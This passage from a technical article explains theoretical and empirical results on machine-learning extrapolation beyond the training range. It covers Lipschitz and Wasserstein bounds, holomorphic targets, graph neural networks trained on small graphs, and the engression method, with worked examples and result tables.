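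3. This holds for every way of pairing, so we can choose the cheapest:

$$\text{average error in use} \;\le\; \text{average training error} + (\hat L + L)\,W(P,Q).$$

With many inputs, the last term is large even for a small shift. Suppose training inputs are uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d and the inputs in use are uniform on [0, 1 + δ]^d. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, put the distance at roughly δ√d, which is 1 for d = 100 and δ = 0.1. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the actual distance is between 0.50 and 0.58. With sides 10% longer, only about one in 14,000 points of the larger cube lies inside the original one.

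If the target is the sum of the 100 inputs divided by 10, then $L = 1$. For a model with $\hat L = 1$ and no training error, the bound guarantees only that the average error in use is at most about 1. Always predicting 5, the training average, would give an average error of about 0.5.

More training data can't fix this. They reduce the training error, but the distance between the two cubes stays the same.

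### Wings, circuits and fluids

In experiments, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang found that the error outside the training range kept falling as they added data. One experiment used a standard ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. They trained ordinary networks on 10 to 1,280 examples and tested them on wider ranges of all ten inputs. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples for every range they tried, though more slowly for wider ranges.

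They did the same for two other engineering formulas, one for an amplifier circuit and one for a piston. For these they report the powers, which show how much more data it takes to halve the error:

| Formula | Range in use | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, 6 inputs | Same as training | $m^{-0.40}$ | 5.7 times as much |
| Circuit, 6 inputs | 30% wider | $m^{-0.19}$ | 38 times as much |
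| Piston, 7 inputs | Same as training | $m^{-0.44}$ | 4.8 times as much |
| Piston, 7 inputs | 40% wider | $m^{-0.21}$ | 27 times as much |

Here m is the number of training examples. Extrapolation worked, but at a high price in data.

The hardest test involved the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A network had to predict how swirls in a two-dimensional fluid would develop from their initial state. Adcock and colleagues trained it on up to 4,800 smooth initial states and tested it on rougher ones, which have more fine detail. The error again fell with more data at every level of roughness, but it fell more slowly for rougher states.

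In both the wing and the fluid experiments, the Wasserstein distance was much larger than the squared error. That comparison leaves out the Lipschitz constants, so it doesn't give the value of the bound. The continued fall in error is better evidence that the bound is too loose, because a bound with a fixed distance term can't explain it.

### Functions that a small region determines

Adcock and colleagues explain the results by assuming that the target is *holomorphic*. A holomorphic function equals a power series, a sum of the form $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots$, near every point, real or complex. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are holomorphic everywhere. The function 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic except at x = −3, where it has a *singularity*. The function |x| is not holomorphic at 0, where it has a kink.

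If two functions are holomorphic on the whole line and agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. This removes the basic obstacle described in the first section, that two targets can agree on the training support and differ outside it. Holomorphy is a much stronger assumption than Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds on derivatives.

A fitted model never matches the target exactly, and small errors can grow quickly outside the training data. For example, one polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 for every x from −1 to 1, but reaches 512 at x = 1.25. If a model's error has this shape and never exceeds 0.001 in the training range, it is about 0.5 at x = 1.25.

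To control such errors, Adcock and colleagues restrict the class of models. Let Δ be the largest possible ratio between how much two models in the class can disagree anywhere in the region of use and how much they disagree in training (as a root mean square). Then, for any model g in the class,

$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; \text{error of } g \text{ in use} + \Delta\,(\text{training error of } g + \text{training error of } \hat f).$$

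This follows because $\hat f$ and g differ in use by at most Δ times as much as they differ in training. If the class contains some g that is close to the target in both regions, the error in use shrinks along with the training error. The Lipschitz bound instead adds a fixed amount to the training error, and that amount remains however small the training error gets.

Δ is infinite for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, since two of them can agree on all the training data and differ outside it. It is finite for polynomials with a limited number of terms. Adding terms brings the best polynomial closer to the target but can also raise Δ. The theorem's proof uses k terms, chosen so that Δ is at most √k and the error of the best polynomial falls faster than √k grows.

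### How far the theorem reaches

Suppose each input runs from −1 to 1 in training and from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$ in use. Let $s_i$ be the reach of input i, meaning how far past the edge of the training range the target stays holomorphic in that input. For a target with finitely many inputs, the theorem says that the worst error in the whole region of use falls at least as fast as $(m/\log^4 m)^{-q}$, apart from a term for noise, if

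$$\sum_i \frac{\zeta(\omega_i)^{1+2q}-1}{s_i} < 1, \qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}.$$

Each input that the user extends uses part of a total allowance of 1. Extending an input with a long reach uses little of it, and a faster rate q makes every extension use more. The guarantee holds however the inputs in use are distributed within the region, so they may all lie outside the training range.

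Adcock and colleagues tested this on a function of 32 inputs whose reaches grow quickly (2, 8, 18 and so on). Under the formula, q can be about 0.41 when all ranges are 10% wider and about 0.15 when they are 20% wider. Beyond 34%, the formula gives no guarantee. In the experiment, the error of a polynomial method still fell when the ranges were 80% wider, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

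The theorem covers a region where the ith input's range is √i times as wide as in training, so the 25th input can go five times as far out as any training example.

Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one input, the error inside the training range falls exponentially as the polynomial gains terms, but keeping extrapolation stable slows this to a power of the number of terms. Extrapolation causes no such slowdown with very many inputs, partly because the error inside the range already falls only as a power. Extending all the ranges by the same moderate factor leaves that power unchanged.

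The blessing also depends on most inputs having a long reach, rather than on how many inputs there are. With 100 inputs that each have a reach of 2, the condition allows the ranges to widen by only 0.02%, far less than the 10% stretch of the cube above.

### What the target has to satisfy

A kink or a jump in the region of use breaks the assumption. For example, a metal part's response can have a kink at the load where it starts to bend permanently, and a patient's risk can jump at a treatment threshold. Some singularities don't show on a graph. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but it has a singularity at the imaginary number i. For a model trained between −1 and 1, this singularity makes polynomial extrapolation of this kind fail beyond about x = 1.41, even with perfect data.

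An engineer who knows the simulator's equations can sometimes prove that the outcome is holomorphic and find the nearest singularity. With a black-box simulator, training examples can't establish either, just as they can't establish a Lipschitz constant. In the wing, circuit and piston tests, the researchers knew where the singularities were and kept the region of use short of them, so the tests don't measure how often the assumption is true, only what happens when it is.

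The theorem also doesn't cover the networks in the experiments. Its polynomial method would require solving an impractical number of fitting problems, and its network version uses a special architecture whose hidden weights are restricted to preset values. Both require knowing the region of use in advance, which the ordinary methods in the experiments did not. For every sample size m in the wing experiment, log⁴ m is larger than m, so the theorem gives no useful bound there. The theorem makes the observed trend plausible but doesn't prove that these networks had to follow it.

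The guarantee also depends on low noise. If every observation has an error of typical size σ, the noise term in the bound grows like σ√m/log² m, so more data eventually loosen the guarantee. This hardly matters for a simulator that computes its answer to many digits, but it rules out using the guarantee on most medical or economic data.

### Larger graphs, but a short distance

Another way around the loose bound is to keep the Lipschitz assumption but measure distance differently. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that imitate algorithms on graphs, such as finding the shortest route through a road network. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its numbers using its neighbours' numbers. The aim is to train on small graphs and get correct answers on graphs of any size.

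Wittig and colleagues define a *finite Lipschitz class* relative to a chosen distance. Every model in the class must have a finite Lipschitz constant, and for every radius $r$, there must be a finite set of inputs such that every possible input is within $r$ of at least one of them. If the developer trains on such a set, the pointwise bound limits the error on every graph to the training error plus $(\hat L + L)\,r$. A penalty during training helps keep the model's Lipschitz constant from exceeding the target's.

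A huge graph can be close to a small one under such a distance, because a network with K layers only uses information from within K steps of a node. If two nodes have similar surroundings within K steps, the number of other nodes in their graphs makes little difference. Graph size changes between training and use, but the model isn't extrapolating far in the distance that matters.

For shortest routes, Wittig and colleagues construct a training set of only K + 1 simple graphs. If the training loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, the model's answer for a route of length x is off by at most ε(x + 1) on any graph. With ε = 0.01 and a length of 20, the error is at most 0.21. In experiments with two- and three-layer networks, the test error was about 0.003 on graphs with 64 nodes and on graphs with 1,024.

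The guarantee covers only the best route with at most K steps. In a larger road network, the best route may need more than K steps, and a three-layer network can't find it however well it is trained. Wittig and colleagues also don't prove that ordinary training reaches a low enough loss, although it did in their experiments.

The approach fails for some simple quantities, such as a node's number of neighbours. In a graph where every node is linked to every other, this count is one less than the number of nodes, so it has no upper limit. If this count has Lipschitz constant L, two such graphs whose counts differ by 1 must be at least 1/L apart. There are infinitely many of these graphs, so no finite training set can come close to them all. Averages and minimums over neighbours avoid this problem because they needn't grow with the number of neighbours.

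### Noise that reaches past the edge

Noise weakens the guarantee for holomorphic targets, but Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, use it as a source of information. Most regression methods assume that noise η is added to the outcome, so that Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen assume instead that it is added to the input, before the nonlinear function:

$$Y = g(X+\eta).$$

For example, a crop's yield may depend on the rain that fell on the field, while X is the rain measured at the nearest weather station. When the station records its highest value, some fields will have received more, so their yields contain information about g beyond the range of X.

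If g is increasing, the highest outcomes at a given x come from the largest values of η. Suppose X goes up to 2 and η up to 2. The highest outcomes at x = 2 then equal g(4). A model of the average outcome discards this information, so *engression* fits the whole distribution. Its network $\hat g$ takes x and a random number ε and produces a random outcome. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,|Y-\hat g(X,\varepsilon)| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g(X,\varepsilon)-\hat g(X,\varepsilon')|,$$

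where ε′ is a second, independent random number. The first term pulls the generated outcomes towards the observed ones. The second rewards spread, without which every generated outcome would collapse to the median.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data, engression recovers an increasing, nonlinear g up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ past the edge of the data, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible noise. Monotonicity alone puts no upper limit on g in that region. If g also has a slope of at most L, the possible medians at a distance δ past the edge span a width of $L(\delta-\eta_{\max})$, or zero if δ is smaller than $\eta_{\max}$. For median regression the width is Lδ. With L = 1, $\eta_{\max}$ = 2 and δ = 3, the width is 1 for engression and 3 for median regression. *ANGLE*, by Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), extends engression to angles such as wind directions, and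 also needs stronger assumptions for extrapolation than for ordinary prediction.

Shen and Meinshausen then tested engression on real data from fields such as climate science and public health. In each of 590 tests, they trained the methods on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and predicted another variable in the rest of the range. The table compares each method's squared error with that of the best method in the same test.

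| Method | Error more than 10% above the best | Error more than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% of tests | 3% of tests |
| Network fitted to the median | 44% | 9% |
| Network fitted to the mean | 56% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Quantile forest | 83% | 28% |

These are good results, but they don't show that noise usually enters before the function. With one exception, the researchers predicted each variable in a pair from the other, and the assumption can't be fully true in both directions unless the relationship is linear. Shen and Meinshausen see this as evidence that engression tolerates a false assumption. Another possible reason for the good results is that engression tends towards a straight line when the assumption fails, and many of the real relationships were close to straight outside the training range.

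They prove this tendency in a simple case, with a quadratic target, noise added to the outcome and only two training values of x. If the target is x + x² and the training values are 1 and 2, engression approaches the line 4x − 2. At x = 4 it predicts 14, a moderate error since the true value is 20. Ordinary regression with a quadratic curve has no unique answer here.

Noise in the outcome could be more misleading if its size varies. Under engression's assumption, outcomes spread out more where g is steeper. A measuring instrument that becomes less precise at high readings produces the same pattern, so the model could fit a steepening curve when only the noise is growing. In the noisy logarithm example of Kitouni and colleagues, the noise grew with x while the true curve flattened.

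The theorem also fails if g stops increasing within $\eta_{\max}$ of the edge, because high and low values of the noise can then produce the same outcome. The useful range may be shorter than $\eta_{\max}$, because few observations carry information about g far beyond the edge. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, only 2.3% of the observations at the edge reflect g more than 2 units beyond it. For a deterministic simulator, $\eta_{\max}$ is zero, so engression has no information about g past the last training input.
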